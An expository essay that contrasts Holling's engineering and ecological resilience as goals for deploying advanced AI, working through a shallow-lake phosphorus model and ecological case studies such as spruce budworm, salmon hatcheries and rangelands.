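# Engineering resilience versus ecological resilience as goals for deploying advanced AI

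## Two meanings of resilience

Engineering resilience is the speed at which a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, while ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. The ecologist C. S. Holling drew this distinction in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), a review of work on fish, insects and forests, and gave the two kinds their current names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* (2011) noted that the term was also used in public health preparedness and critical infrastructure protection. Writers on AI governance have since adopted it, but they do not always say which meaning they intend.

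When a storm washes fertiliser off the fields into a clear lake, algae feed on it and the water turns cloudy. Engineering resilience is how quickly the water clears. Ecological resilience is how much more fertiliser the lake could have taken before the algae gained a permanent hold, so that the water stayed murky even after the fertiliser stopped coming. The two measures can give opposite results, because a lake that clears within a fortnight may still be one bad storm away from staying murky, while one that takes all summer to clear may be in no danger.

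### The ball and the valley

Ecologists usually explain this with a picture of a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position represents the condition of the system (in the lake, say, the amount of algae), and the slope represents the forces that push that condition one way or the other. If something nudges a ball at the bottom of a valley, it rolls back. The valley floor is an equilibrium, a state that a system stays in, or returns to, when nothing disturbs it. The whole valley, up to the ridges on either side, is the basin of attraction (or basin), which is the range of conditions from which the system returns to that equilibrium. Beyond the ridge there may be another valley with its own equilibrium.

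Feedbacks, processes that dampen or reinforce one another, create the valleys. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, give the example of the Amazon, where the forest releases moisture that falls again as rain and keeps the forest alive. A regime is a way of working that a system maintains through its own feedbacks. A regime shift is a change from one regime to another, after which different processes hold the system in place. The ball has crossed into the next valley, and the forces that used to return it to the first valley now keep it out. A regime need not be static. Rocha and colleagues complain that the phrase "alternative stable states" has led people to think only of fixed points, when a system that cycles endlessly or behaves chaotically can also be in a regime.

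In the picture, engineering resilience depends on how steep the valley sides are near the floor, because a steep slope brings the ball back fast. Ecological resilience depends on how far away and how high the ridge is. In 1973 Holling proposed measuring resilience by the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim, and speed of return by the slopes of the ground. He admitted that calculating these measures for a real ecosystem would require an enormous amount of knowledge about it.

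The landscape itself can also change. A drawing in Holling's 1996 paper shows one landscape at four stages. The push needed to send the ball into the neighbouring valley gets smaller at each stage, until at the last the ball rolls across without a push. Rocha and colleagues distinguish thresholds from tipping points, terms that most people use interchangeably. A threshold is the ridge between two basins, and a tipping point is the value of an outside condition, such as temperature, at which the landscape changes its layout. *Below the Surface* (2026), which applies the same picture to the institutions of science, equates resilience with the height of the barrier and attributes collapse to the barrier's slow erosion rather than to a sudden shock, although the last shock tends to get the blame.

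### What Holling wrote in 1973 and 1996

Holling changed his terms between his 1973 and 1996 papers, which can confuse people who read both. In 1973 he contrasted resilience with stability. Stability was a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system was more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated on the way. Resilience was a measure of the ability of systems to "absorb changes of state variables, driving variables, and parameters, and still persist". State variables are the quantities that make up the system, such as the number of fish. Driving variables, such as the weather, act on it from outside, and parameters are the rates and strengths of the processes within it. What he called stability in 1973 is roughly what he called engineering resilience in 1996, and what he first called resilience became ecological resilience.

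He criticised ecology's habit, inherited from physics, of studying systems close to equilibrium because the mathematics is manageable there. That habit suits a device built to do a particular job under a narrow range of predictable conditions, where small departures from the performance goal matter and should be corrected at once. It suits a lake or a forest much less well, because unexpected things keep happening to them and the more pressing concern is whether they will survive in recognisable form. One of his examples is a small crater lake in Italy whose history scientists had reconstructed from its sediments. From the last glacial period until Roman times, the lake stayed in much the same unproductive condition while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the flow of water, and the whole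 aquatic system changed.

Holling needed two words because a system can have one property without the other. It can fluctuate wildly and still be very hard to destroy. He cited an analysis of thirty years of Canadian records on forest insects. Populations in harsh climates swung widely but survived extremes, while those in mild climates held steady and coped worse when an extreme came. The records show that steadiness is poor evidence of safety, but they don't establish that fluctuation is good for systems in general, since the populations had presumably evolved to suit their local weather.

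The 1996 paper gave the pair its names and attached a list of values to each. Engineering resilience goes with efficiency, constancy and predictability; ecological resilience with persistence, change and unpredictability. Holling condensed this into a contrast between maintaining the efficiency of a function and maintaining its existence. He linked the first aim to fail-safe design, which in his usage means design intended to keep the system from failing, and the second to safe-fail design, which accepts that failures will come and tries to make them survivable. (He also counted resistance to being moved, along with speed of return, as part of engineering resilience. Later authors mostly keep the speed.)

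Holling argued that which kind of resilience matters depends on whether a system has more than one stable state. If it has only one, it always returns there eventually, so no disturbance can dislodge it for good and only the return time is left to measure. If it has a second, return time can mislead, because it describes only recovery from disturbances that the system survives. In principle, this makes the choice a factual question about the system, but Holling thought that in practice people followed the traditions of their discipline. He also allowed that a system might have a single stable state because somebody designed it that way, a case that matters a good deal for machines. He objected to assuming the same of nature, where he thought managers who held a fishery or a forest steady could end up making it less able to absorb disturbance.

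He also wrote that attributing the near-equilibrium view to engineers stereotypes them, since designers of high-performance aircraft deliberately work at the edge of instability. Neither kind of resilience is good in itself, as a polluted lake can be extremely resilient. Researchers still use the distinction. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021), a mathematical review, sorts most of the available indicators of resilience into the same two branches, and *Network resilience* (2020) describes the engineering sense as probably the most commonly used.

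### Resilience engineering is a different subject

Resilience engineering is a field of safety research that, despite the similar name, has no special connection to engineering resilience. It studies how organisations such as hospitals and airlines keep working under pressure. According to Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, it grew out of the safety engineering community around the end of the twentieth century. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* gives a working definition of a resilient system as one that adjusts its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that it can go on performing as required. This definition does not require the system to return to an earlier state.

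Researchers in the field also disagree about what the word means. In *Four concepts for resilience*, Woods (2015), a systems engineer at Ohio State University and one of the field's founders, sorted the existing uses into four. Rebound is recovery from trauma and return to equilibrium, which is the same idea as engineering resilience. Robustness is the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances, and is closest to the width of Holling's basin. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past the limits it was ready for. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance at those limits. Sustained adaptability is a network's capacity, built into how it is organised, to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change over the long run.

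Woods mainly uses the concept of graceful extensibility. His examples in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) include emergency rooms that reorganise themselves after a mass casualty event, and operators of large online services who accept small failures, even at busy times, because staff learn from them how to spot anomalies and stop them spreading. This kind of adaptation doesn't fit naturally into the ball-and-valley picture. The closest equivalent is a crew raising the ridge while the ball is rolling up it, which organisations, unlike lakes, can do.

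Specialists still confuse resilience engineering with Holling's engineering resilience. *Do Resilience Metrics of Water Distribution Systems Really Assess Resilience?* (2023) derives the field from Holling's concept, and Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, describe the field's focus as faster recovery towards a single equilibrium. That may be fair to some of the quantitative work done under the field's name, but it is hard to reconcile with Woods, who treats rebound as only one of four meanings of resilience and does not build on it.

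### What an earlier state and a function are for AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the model responds. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access to them runs a hosted service. It can refuse some requests, watch for misuse and change the model at any time. A developer that publishes the weights has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot withdraw. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on preparing society for such models, points out that users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards cheaply. Developers often update hosted services, either by replacing the weights or by changing only the instructions and filters around them. Businesses that have built on the service receive these updates whether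 they want them or not. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore an earlier version, which is called a rollback.

Models can also act as agents, connected to tools such as email, a code repository or a payment system and left to pursue a task over many steps. Rolling back the model does not undo what the agent has done, such as sending a message. "Earlier state" therefore has a precise meaning for the model, which is a file and, unlike a lake, may have an exact copy in storage. The term is much looser for the world around the model, which includes staff who have stopped doing the work by hand and attackers who have learned a new trick. "Function" refers to what happens in that surrounding world. *AI and Resilience* (Tennison, 2024) mentions AI in the management of hospital beds, where the function is getting patients into beds. A different model, or a nurse with a list, might also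 do this. Many such functions can depend on a single model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) warns that a small defect in a widely reused model can spread to every application built on it, causing failures that look separate to happen together.

### Restoring the old state or keeping functions going

Those who deploy advanced AI, including both the company that trained the model and the hospital or bank that relies on it, can aim to restore what was there before or to keep essential functions going through change. If a good earlier version of the model exists and little outside the model has changed, both aims lead the deployer to roll back. The aims call for different actions when the old state can't be restored, or when restoring it would bring back the weakness that caused the trouble.

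Few people have compared engineering and ecological resilience as goals for deploying advanced AI. One reason may be that discussion of AI safety is, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes it, almost entirely about preventing failures and giving systems the right aims (alignment). Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds the same emphasis in the safety policies of leading developers, which neglect how institutions would coordinate once prevention has failed. Other research connects AI to ecology, but it studies what AI does to ecosystems. *Expert Assessment* (2025), for instance, warns that optimising for efficiency removes the diversity and redundancy on which ecosystems' resilience often relies.

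*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for measuring how well a country could withstand harms from AI, comes closest to addressing the question. In one paragraph, it describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system's existing structure and identity, and adapting or transforming, which may require changing the status quo, and says this tension is relevant to advanced AI. The framework then scores coping and adaptive capacity separately, which is sensible for a set of indicators but leaves open what a deployer should do when the two conflict. Kolt and colleagues urge policymakers to borrow adaptive management and resilience from environmental governance, so that rules change with new information while the larger goals stay fixed. Tennison, reporting on a 2024 workshop, noted that resilience can mean recovery from a shock, which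 needs spare capacity that efficient systems lack, or the stubborn survival of old ways of working. *R²AI* (2025) cites Holling in proposing that AI systems have "resistance" to known threats and "resilience" to unforeseen ones, but its "resilience" includes recovering, adapting and improving, so its distinction does not match Holling's.

The two meanings were already mixed in the article that brought resilience into the law of emerging technologies, including AI. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, introduce the term as the capacity of a system to recover after harm has occurred. They also write that a resilience approach "does not necessarily try to maintain stability or equilibrium" and should protect a system's core values and functions as it changes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote this second passage when they apply the idea to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's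 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A deployer using the first definition would judge its response by how soon things returned to normal, while one using the second could succeed even if they never did.

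## A lake model that separates the two meanings

The lake that stays murky after the fertiliser stops has a standard mathematical model, small enough to work through on a pocket calculator, in which both kinds of resilience come out as numbers. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, used it to ask how much phosphorus people should let into a lake that might not recover. Phosphorus is the nutrient in fertiliser and sewage that most often limits the growth of algae. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, wrote the model in a simpler form:

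dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, including what the algae hold, and dx/dt is how fast that amount is changing. The first term, a, is the inflow from the surrounding land, called the load. The second, bx, is the phosphorus lost by flowing out of the lake and sinking to the bottom, which increases in proportion to x. The third term is recycling, the phosphorus that comes back out of the mud.

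Recycling follows an S-shaped curve. It is about 0.04 when x is 0.2, reaches 0.5 when x is 1, and levels off towards a maximum of 1. In deep lakes, the curve has this shape because iron in the mud binds phosphorus only while the bottom water contains oxygen. Dead algae sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen, and the iron then releases phosphorus that feeds more algae. In shallow lakes, the feedback depends on underwater plants. They hold the mud in place and suppress algae, as Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, but they need light, which murky water blocks.

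Mäler and colleagues rescaled the model to remove physical units. An x of 1 is the amount of phosphorus at which recycling runs at half its maximum rate, and a load of 0.05 is one-twentieth of the maximum recycling rate. One unit of time is how long recycling at its maximum rate would take to raise x by 1. The constant b compares how fast the lake loses phosphorus with how fast its mud can return it. Estimates of these quantities vary widely between lakes, so the numbers that follow illustrate the model's behavior and do not describe any particular lake.

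### Measuring return rate and basin width

The lake is in equilibrium when inflow plus recycling equals loss. With b = 0.52 and a = 0.05, this happens at three values of x: about 0.126, 0.579 and 1.314. The lowest is the clear state and the highest is the murky one. In the clear state, recycling supplies about a quarter of the phosphorus entering the water. In the murky state it supplies 0.633 against an inflow of 0.05, more than twelve times as much, so cutting the inflow does little on its own.

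The middle equilibrium, x = 0.579, is unstable and is the threshold between the two valleys. A lake exactly at this level would stay there. With slightly more phosphorus, gains exceed losses and x climbs to 1.314. The reverse happens with slightly less, and x falls to 0.126.

To measure engineering resilience, move the lake a small distance d away from a stable equilibrium. Loss rises by b times d, and recycling rises by d times the slope of the recycling curve at that point. What pulls the lake back is the difference between them. The return rate is therefore

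b − 2x/(1 + x²)²

where the second part is the slope of the recycling curve at the equilibrium. In the clear state the slope is 0.245, so the return rate is 0.520 − 0.245 = 0.275. In the murky state the slope is 0.354 and the return rate 0.166. A small disturbance halves in about 2.5 units of time in the clear lake and 4.2 in the murky one. At the threshold the formula gives a negative number, −0.13, because disturbances there grow.

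Ecological resilience is the distance from the stable equilibrium to the threshold, or the basin width. It is 0.579 − 0.126 = 0.453 for the clear state and 1.314 − 0.579 = 0.735 for the murky state. Each distance is measured in one direction, because only adding phosphorus can tip a clear lake and only removing it can tip a murky one. The clear state has more engineering resilience, and the murky state has more ecological resilience.

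Suppose a storm washes a pulse of phosphorus into the lake. A pulse of 0.4 raises the clear lake's phosphorus from 0.126 to 0.526, which is below the threshold, and the lake clears again. A pulse of 0.5 raises it to 0.626, and the lake turns murky and stays murky, even though the inflow after the storm is the same as before.

The return rate reveals little about large disturbances, even one that the lake absorbs. At 0.526 the forces on the lake almost cancel out, and the disturbance takes about 13 units of time to halve rather than 2.5. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, traced much of the confusion over the word "resilience" to a difference in where people applied it. The ecologist Stuart Pimm had defined it by what happens near the equilibrium, where a linear approximation works, while Holling was concerned with the edge of the basin, where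 the approximation fails.

The two measures do not always disagree. The table gives the results for the same lake, with b = 0.52, at three loads.

| Load | Clear state | Threshold | Murky state | Return rate, clear | Return rate, murky | Basin width, clear | Basin width, murky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.066 | 0.750 | 1.165 | 0.389 | 0.101 | 0.684 | 0.415 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.579 | 1.314 | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.453 | 0.735 |
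| 0.07 | 0.236 | 0.401 | 1.420 | 0.096 | 0.208 | 0.165 | 1.019 |

At the lowest load the clear state scores higher on both measures, and at the highest load the murky state does. The measures conflict only in between, where the clear state has already lost much of its basin but still recovers quickly. The same conflict appears with a much steeper recycling curve. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015), a paper on measuring stability in systems subject to chance, uses a lake model in which the exponent is 8 instead of 2. Applying the same two formulas to its equilibria gives the clear state a higher return rate (about 0.90, against 0.80 for the murky state) but a narrower basin (0.43, against 0.52).

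### Why slower recovery can warn of a shift

Raising the load from 0.05 to 0.07 nearly doubles the phosphorus in the clear lake, from 0.126 to 0.236, but the water is still clear compared with the murky state at 1.420. The lake's ability to absorb a shock has changed much more. The clear basin has shrunk from 0.453 to about 0.16, so a pulse of 0.2, which the lake would have absorbed easily before, now tips it into the murky state. The return rate has fallen from 0.275 to about 0.10.

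Both numbers fall because the clear state and the threshold are moving towards each other. At a load of about 0.0735 they meet, at x = 0.314, and the clear state ceases to exist. This is a fold bifurcation, and *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) sets out the mathematics. At the fold, the slope of the recycling curve equals b, so the return rate is zero. Just before it, the return rate is very nearly proportional to the width of the basin. This is the theoretical case for using slow recovery as a warning. A manager cannot see the basin's edge in a lake that has never crossed it, but near a fold, the lake's recovery from small disturbances is a guide to how close that edge is.

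The manager does not need to disturb the lake, because weather does so constantly. When recovery is slow, each small shock has not fully faded when the next arrives, so successive measurements are more alike (higher autocorrelation) and the shocks add up to larger swings (higher variance). For small random shocks, variance is inversely proportional to the return rate. A fall in the return rate from 0.275 to 0.096 almost triples the variance and raises the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart from 0.76 to 0.91.

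Slowing is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it can occur where no shift is possible. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) concluded that recovery may also slow before gradual, reversible changes, and that ecologists still lacked indicators specific to catastrophic ones. In the lake equation, for example, a lake with b = 0.66 has only one equilibrium at any load, but at a load of about 0.131 its return rate drops to 0.01, far below that of the lake in the table at 0.07. Around that point, the phosphorus level responds sharply to small changes in load, but it never jumps, and it goes back down when the load does.

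Return rates can also mislead when comparing two lakes. A lake with b = 0.6 and a load of 0.08 has a return rate of 0.24, slightly slower than the 0.275 of the first lake at a load of 0.05. Yet only the first lake, which recovers faster, has a murky state to fall into.

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, tested the link between the two measures in yeast. Yeast cells break down sugar outside their walls and share the products, so a population that gets too sparse cannot feed itself and dies out. The researchers moved the cells into fresh medium every day. In some populations they raised the dilution by 10 per cent a day, which mimics a rising death rate, and in others they cut the sugar by 20 per cent a day. Both sets collapsed within weeks, and variation rose in both before the collapse.

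They also mapped the stable and unstable population sizes under fixed conditions, which gave them the basin width directly. Return rate and basin width both fell under each kind of stress, but in different proportions. For the same loss of basin width, dilution slowed recovery more than sugar shortage did, and so gave a stronger warning. When two conditions changed at once, one measure could rise while the other fell. This makes the signal harder to use outside the laboratory, where several conditions usually change together. Results from real lakes have been mixed, and O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) titled their paper *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

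### Hysteresis and the three classes of lake

In the lake with b = 0.52, the clear state disappears when the load rises just past 0.0735, and phosphorus climbs from 0.314 to about 1.44. Lowering the load to 0.07, 0.05 or even 0.03 does not restore the clear state, because the murky state also exists at those loads. The murky state disappears only when the load drops below about 0.020, and phosphorus then falls to around 0.04. A rise of a few per cent from 0.07 is therefore enough to cause the shift, but reversing it takes a cut of nearly three-quarters.

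This is hysteresis, in which undoing a shift takes a larger reversal of conditions than the change that caused it. At any load between 0.020 and 0.0735, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history.

The size of the gap depends on b. The lake is at rest when the load equals bx − x²/(1 + x²). If this quantity always increases with x, each load has exactly one resting level of phosphorus. That is the case when b is greater than the maximum slope of the recycling curve, which is 3√3/8 (about 0.65) and occurs at x = 1/√3 (about 0.577). A lake with b above 0.65 is therefore reversible. Its phosphorus may rise steeply over some range of loads, but it falls along the same path when the load is reduced.

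When b is below 0.65, the quantity rises, dips and rises again. The top of the first rise is the load at which the lake flips to murky, and the bottom of the dip is the load at which it recovers. The dip gets deeper as b gets smaller. With b = 0.6, the lake flips at 0.102 and recovers at 0.090, so a modest cut in load would restore it. With b = 0.52, it flips at 0.074 and recovers at 0.020.

Once the bottom of the dip reaches zero, no cut in the load can clear the lake, since a load cannot be negative. When a is zero, a murky state persists only if bx² − x + b = 0 has a solution, which requires b to be 0.5 or less. Lakes with b of 0.5 or below are therefore irreversible, while those with b between 0.5 and 0.65 are hysteretic. The limits come from Mäler and colleagues, and the names from Carpenter and colleagues, who defined the classes by how a lake responds when people reduce the phosphorus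 input and do nothing else.

When b = 0.48, a lake that has turned murky settles at x = 1.333 even if every farm and sewer around it stops discharging. At that level it loses 0.64 per unit of time and the mud returns the same amount. "Irreversible" here means only that reducing the load will not clear the lake. Other measures can, because they change b or move x directly. Mäler and colleagues mention releasing certain fish, and Krueger and colleagues list removing the phosphorus-laden mud, binding the phosphorus chemically and changing the water level.

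While the water is clear, an irreversible lake and a hysteretic one have similar phosphorus levels. At a load of 0.05, the level is 0.150 in the irreversible lake (b = 0.48) and 0.126 in the hysteretic lake (b = 0.52). A manager measuring only phosphorus would have little reason to treat them differently, although a mistake would be hard to reverse in the hysteretic lake and, if the load is the only control, permanent in the irreversible one.

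### What the model leaves out

The equation leaves out chance, but weather delivers phosphorus in irregular bursts, and several modest ones in quick succession can have the same effect as one large pulse. Krueger and colleagues distinguish shifts caused by fluctuations from shifts that occur when a slowly changing condition removes the equilibrium, as happens to the clear lake at a load of 0.0735. With enough noise, a lake will usually tip before it reaches that load, because the shrinking basin becomes too narrow to hold it.

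This affects how much phosphorus a lake should receive. Mäler and colleagues calculated the best constant load for a lake with b = 0.6, weighing the benefit to farmers against the damage to the water. With the weights they assumed, the best load was 0.1, just below the 0.102 at which the lake flips. At a load of 0.1, the clear state is at 0.33 and the threshold at 0.5, so a pulse of about 0.17 would tip the lake. Mäler and colleagues noted that a small mistake at this load could be costly, and that recovery would mean cutting the load below 0.09 before raising it again. Carpenter and colleagues found more generally that calculations usually give higher loads when they ignore variable weather, policy delays and uncertainty about the lake, so a manager who wants the greatest economic benefit should set a lower target than those calculations suggest.

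The model also treats the mud as an inexhaustible store that never changes, which is probably its largest simplification. In *Time scale of resilience loss*, a study that models water and mud separately, phosphorus leaves the water at a rate of 0.85 a year but leaves the mud at no more than 0.02 a year, so the mud fills and empties over decades. In models of this kind the maximum rate of recycling is proportional to the phosphorus in the mud, so b falls as the mud fills. A reversible lake with b = 0.9 would have b = 0.45, and be irreversible, once its mud held twice as much. The phosphorus in the mud is a slow variable, a gradually changing condition that sets the size of the basin, and it can grow for years while the water stays clear. Even an "irreversible" murky lake would eventually bury or flush out its phosphorus if inflow stopped, though that might take longer than anyone is prepared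 to wait.

*Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Gromov and Upmann, 2021), a survey of two decades of this research, describes a version with three linked equations, for soil, water and mud. It reduces to the simple equation if the amount in the mud is held constant. Because the load depends on what people around the lake decide to do, *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) simulates those people too. In the simple equation, the load is set from outside and the state of the lake does not affect it.

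When the state also affects the slow variable, a system can cycle. Ludwig and colleagues describe a model of the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars strip North American conifers. As the trees grow, the foliage passes a threshold and the insect population explodes. The insects then kill the trees, the foliage declines, and the insect population eventually crashes. Outbreaks recur in a long, regular cycle, and Ludwig and colleagues suggest that stopping it could do more harm than the outbreaks. Some shallow lakes cycle in a similar way. According to Krueger and colleagues, plants clear the water for a time but also trap nutrients, until phosphorus released from the lake bottom ends their dominance. The simple equation cannot describe such a lake, because with a fixed load and a single variable, x can only settle to a steady value.

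The model also leaves out the speed of change. In some systems, a fast change in conditions can cause a shift that the same change made slowly would not, because the system cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium. In the lake equation, a clear lake stays clear when the load rises from 0.05 to 0.07, whether the rise takes a day or a century. The equation also treats the lake as one well-mixed body of water, although depth and circulation both affect whether a second state exists at all. Some studies that followed lakes over many years found phosphorus and algae rising in proportion, with no sign of a second state.

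## How steady control weakens ecosystems, and the evidence for lasting shifts

The lake equation shows how a system can lose most of its basin while it still looks healthy. Holling came to the same idea by watching agencies manage forests, fish and rangeland. In his 1996 paper, he argued that an agency that holds one valuable quantity steady usually succeeds at first, but that this success leaves the ecosystem less able to absorb a shock. If he is right, managers who pursue engineering resilience reduce ecological resilience. His evidence comes mainly from three cases, some of which support his argument better than others.

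### Spruce budworm in New Brunswick

After the Second World War, New Brunswick's forest managers used wartime aircraft and pesticides against the spruce budworm, a moth whose outbreaks kill conifers across eastern Canada. Through the 1950s and 1960s, spraying preserved enough foliage to delay the trees' deaths, which kept the pulp and paper industry supplied with wood. Companies responded by building more mills.

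Spraying against the budworm kept alive the trees whose death normally ends an outbreak, so the insects persisted in moderate numbers, and the partly protected foliage became more uniform over larger areas. In the early 1970s Holling judged that the forest had become vulnerable to a more intense and extensive outbreak than any before it, and that holding it off would take increasing vigilance.

Spraying had become more expensive as oil prices rose and as agencies changed their methods under public pressure, partly over effects on human health. Agency staff still believed that they had the damage under control and plenty of timber to cut. The crisis came in the late 1970s, when a forest inventory showed too little wood to supply the existing mills, because of past cutting and because years of moderate defoliation had worn down the mature stands. A new law then restructured licensing and forest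 management and gave local companies more freedom to innovate within regional goals. Holling counts this as recovery through crisis, "an adaptive lurch of learning", though he calls the path out of the crisis hesitant.

The case is good evidence that successful control can lead to dependence and complacency. It is weaker evidence for a regime shift, since Holling does not report that the forest changed into something else, and overcutting would have caused some of the shortage even without the budworm. Holling was also close to the events, since the models whose forecast the inventory confirmed were partly his own work.

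### Salmon hatcheries and cattle ranches

On the Pacific coast of North America, agencies protected spawning salmon and raised young fish in hatcheries to make the catch larger and more predictable. This worked quickly, and commercial and sport fishermen invested more and fished harder. The hatchery stocks could replace the fish that were caught, but the less productive wild stocks could not, and more and more of them died out locally. That left the industry dependent on a few artificially enhanced stocks, whose productivity then began to decline as ocean conditions changed.

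The coast lost variety in its fish stocks. Holling compares such variety to an investor's portfolio, in which a bad year for one holding need not be a bad year for the others. Ending the extra fishing would not bring back a stock that has died out, so this loss is more strictly permanent than the clouding of a lake. However, the immediate cause was overfishing, which the hatcheries encouraged by making fishing profitable. The case shows how people react to a steady supply, but it provides little evidence about whether steadiness harms fish directly.

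The theoretical study *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* gives some support to the idea that losing variety narrows the basin. In its basic model, a lightly harvested resource reached a sustainable outcome from any starting point. That was no longer true when the ecosystem's functioning depended on its biodiversity. Fewer combinations of harvest and natural productivity were sustainable, and for a given combination, fewer starting points led to a sustainable outcome.

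Holling's clearest case is the semi-arid grassland of east and south Africa. Under natural conditions, herds of wild grazers grazed an area heavily and then moved on, which kept two groups of grasses in balance. One had deep roots and could survive grazing and drought. The other turned sunlight into plant material more efficiently, but grazers preferred it and drought killed it more easily because most of its mass was above ground. The productive grasses gained on the hardy ones between bouts of grazing, until the next bout set the productive grasses back.

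Ranchers replaced the pulses of intense grazing with a moderate number of cattle that stayed all the time. This gave the productive grasses a constant advantage, and the land yielded more. But the hardy grasses had also protected the soil's ability to hold water, and as they declined, the pasture became less able to cope with drought. A drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the grassland into woody shrubland. Holling describes such changes as essentially irreversible, because the soil and the movement of water also change in ways that sustain the new state. An observer who measured only yearly pasture growth would have seen an improvement until the drought.

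Holling also saw a common pattern in which agencies became more short-sighted as they became more efficient, industries became more dependent, and the public lost trust. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, called this a pathology that more regulation could not cure. They proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should try to retain critical types and ranges of natural variation, but managers must still work out which types are critical. Later writers have also stated the theory loosely and inconsistently, which makes it difficult to test.

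### Warm-blooded animals as a counterexample

Three cases picked by the theory's own author can't establish a general law, and Holling looked for a counterexample. He found one in birds and mammals. A warm-blooded animal keeps its internal temperature within a narrow band, close to the temperature that would kill it, and spends about ten times as much energy on metabolism as a cold-blooded animal does. The budworm and cattle cases suggest that such animals should be fragile, but they have been very successful.

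Holling then collected figures from the physiological literature on the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive. The range was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, whose surroundings vary most. It was about 30 for cold-blooded animals living in water, which warms and cools more slowly, and about 20 for warm-blooded animals. He concluded that reducing variation in a living system "inevitably leads to loss of resilience" in the part under regulation.

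"Inevitably" is far too strong for this evidence. Holling gave only one rounded figure for each of three broad groups, without the number of species or the spread within each group. The groups differ in ancestry, body size and way of life as well as in how variable their surroundings are. The direction of cause is also unclear. Steady temperatures may have allowed tolerance to shrink over evolutionary time, or animals that tolerated little may have gained the most from keeping their temperature steady. The equivalent of what managers do to a forest would be to reduce the variation one animal experiences and check what it can still survive, which a comparison across species doesn't do.

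Holling explained why warm-blooded animals can hold their temperature steady without the weakening that steady control causes in ecosystems. They use five different mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to generating heat. None is especially efficient, but their ranges overlap, so if one falls short, another is usually working. He saw the same arrangement in the 35 species of insect-eating birds that influence when budworm outbreaks begin, each of which hunts most effectively at a different density of prey. Spraying, by contrast, was a single method run by an agency that had gradually lost touch with the forest.

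Regulation also moves variation elsewhere. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady tolerates less change in that temperature, but it can stay active in both cold and heat and live in places its cold-blooded relatives cannot. This substantially qualifies Holling's general claim. Tight control may make the controlled part more fragile, but whether the whole system suffers depends on how many independent means of control it has and on what the steadiness allows it to do.

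### Models in which smoothing backfires

A computer model can compare the same ecosystem with and without smoothing, which Holling's comparison did not do. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) did this for a lake, a fishery and a rangeland in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. The "safe operating space" is the set of conditions under which an ecosystem is unlikely to cross a known threshold. In each model, a manager tried to reduce fluctuations over a few years, the timescale of budgets and elections.

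The model lake is based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its water stays clear while the phosphorus load is below 1.47 grams per square metre a year, cycles between 1.47 and 1.84, and turns murky above 1.84. A manager adjusts a sewage plant's discharge slightly to offset recent shocks. These adjustments reduce the variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increase it over longer ones. As a result, the lake begins to leave the clear state at lower loads.

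Smoothing makes neighbouring years more alike, so bad years come in runs, and a run can tip the lake just as several modest storms in quick succession can. Linear control systems follow a strict version of this, called Bode's law, under which reducing variation at some frequencies must increase it at others. Carpenter and colleagues compare it to a waterbed, which rises in one place when pushed down in another. No equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems such as lakes, so they had to rely on simulation.

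In the fishery model, steady control made the population collapse at a lower intensity of fishing, whether the manager offset environmental shocks directly or adjusted the catch to keep it even. Evening out the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, which did further damage. In the rangeland model, the manager used fire, cutting or herbicide on woody plants to steady the amount of grass, and the grass then collapsed to nothing at a cattle density it would otherwise have survived. When the manager instead accepted bigger year-to-year swings in exchange for smaller long-term ones, grass stayed abundant at every cattle density in the simulations.

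These are strong results about three models, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they rest on a limited family of models. The results also cover only steadying in which the manager responds to shocks that have already arrived. Planting a strip of trees that stops storm runoff from reaching a lake reduces variation at every timescale, and nothing in the models suggests that this would harm the lake. Carpenter and colleagues also note that the direct control of environmental shocks they simulate would be impossible in many ecosystems. The models therefore show that smoothing can shrink the basin, by a mechanism that Holling had not spelled out, but they do not show how often real managers smooth in the harmful way.

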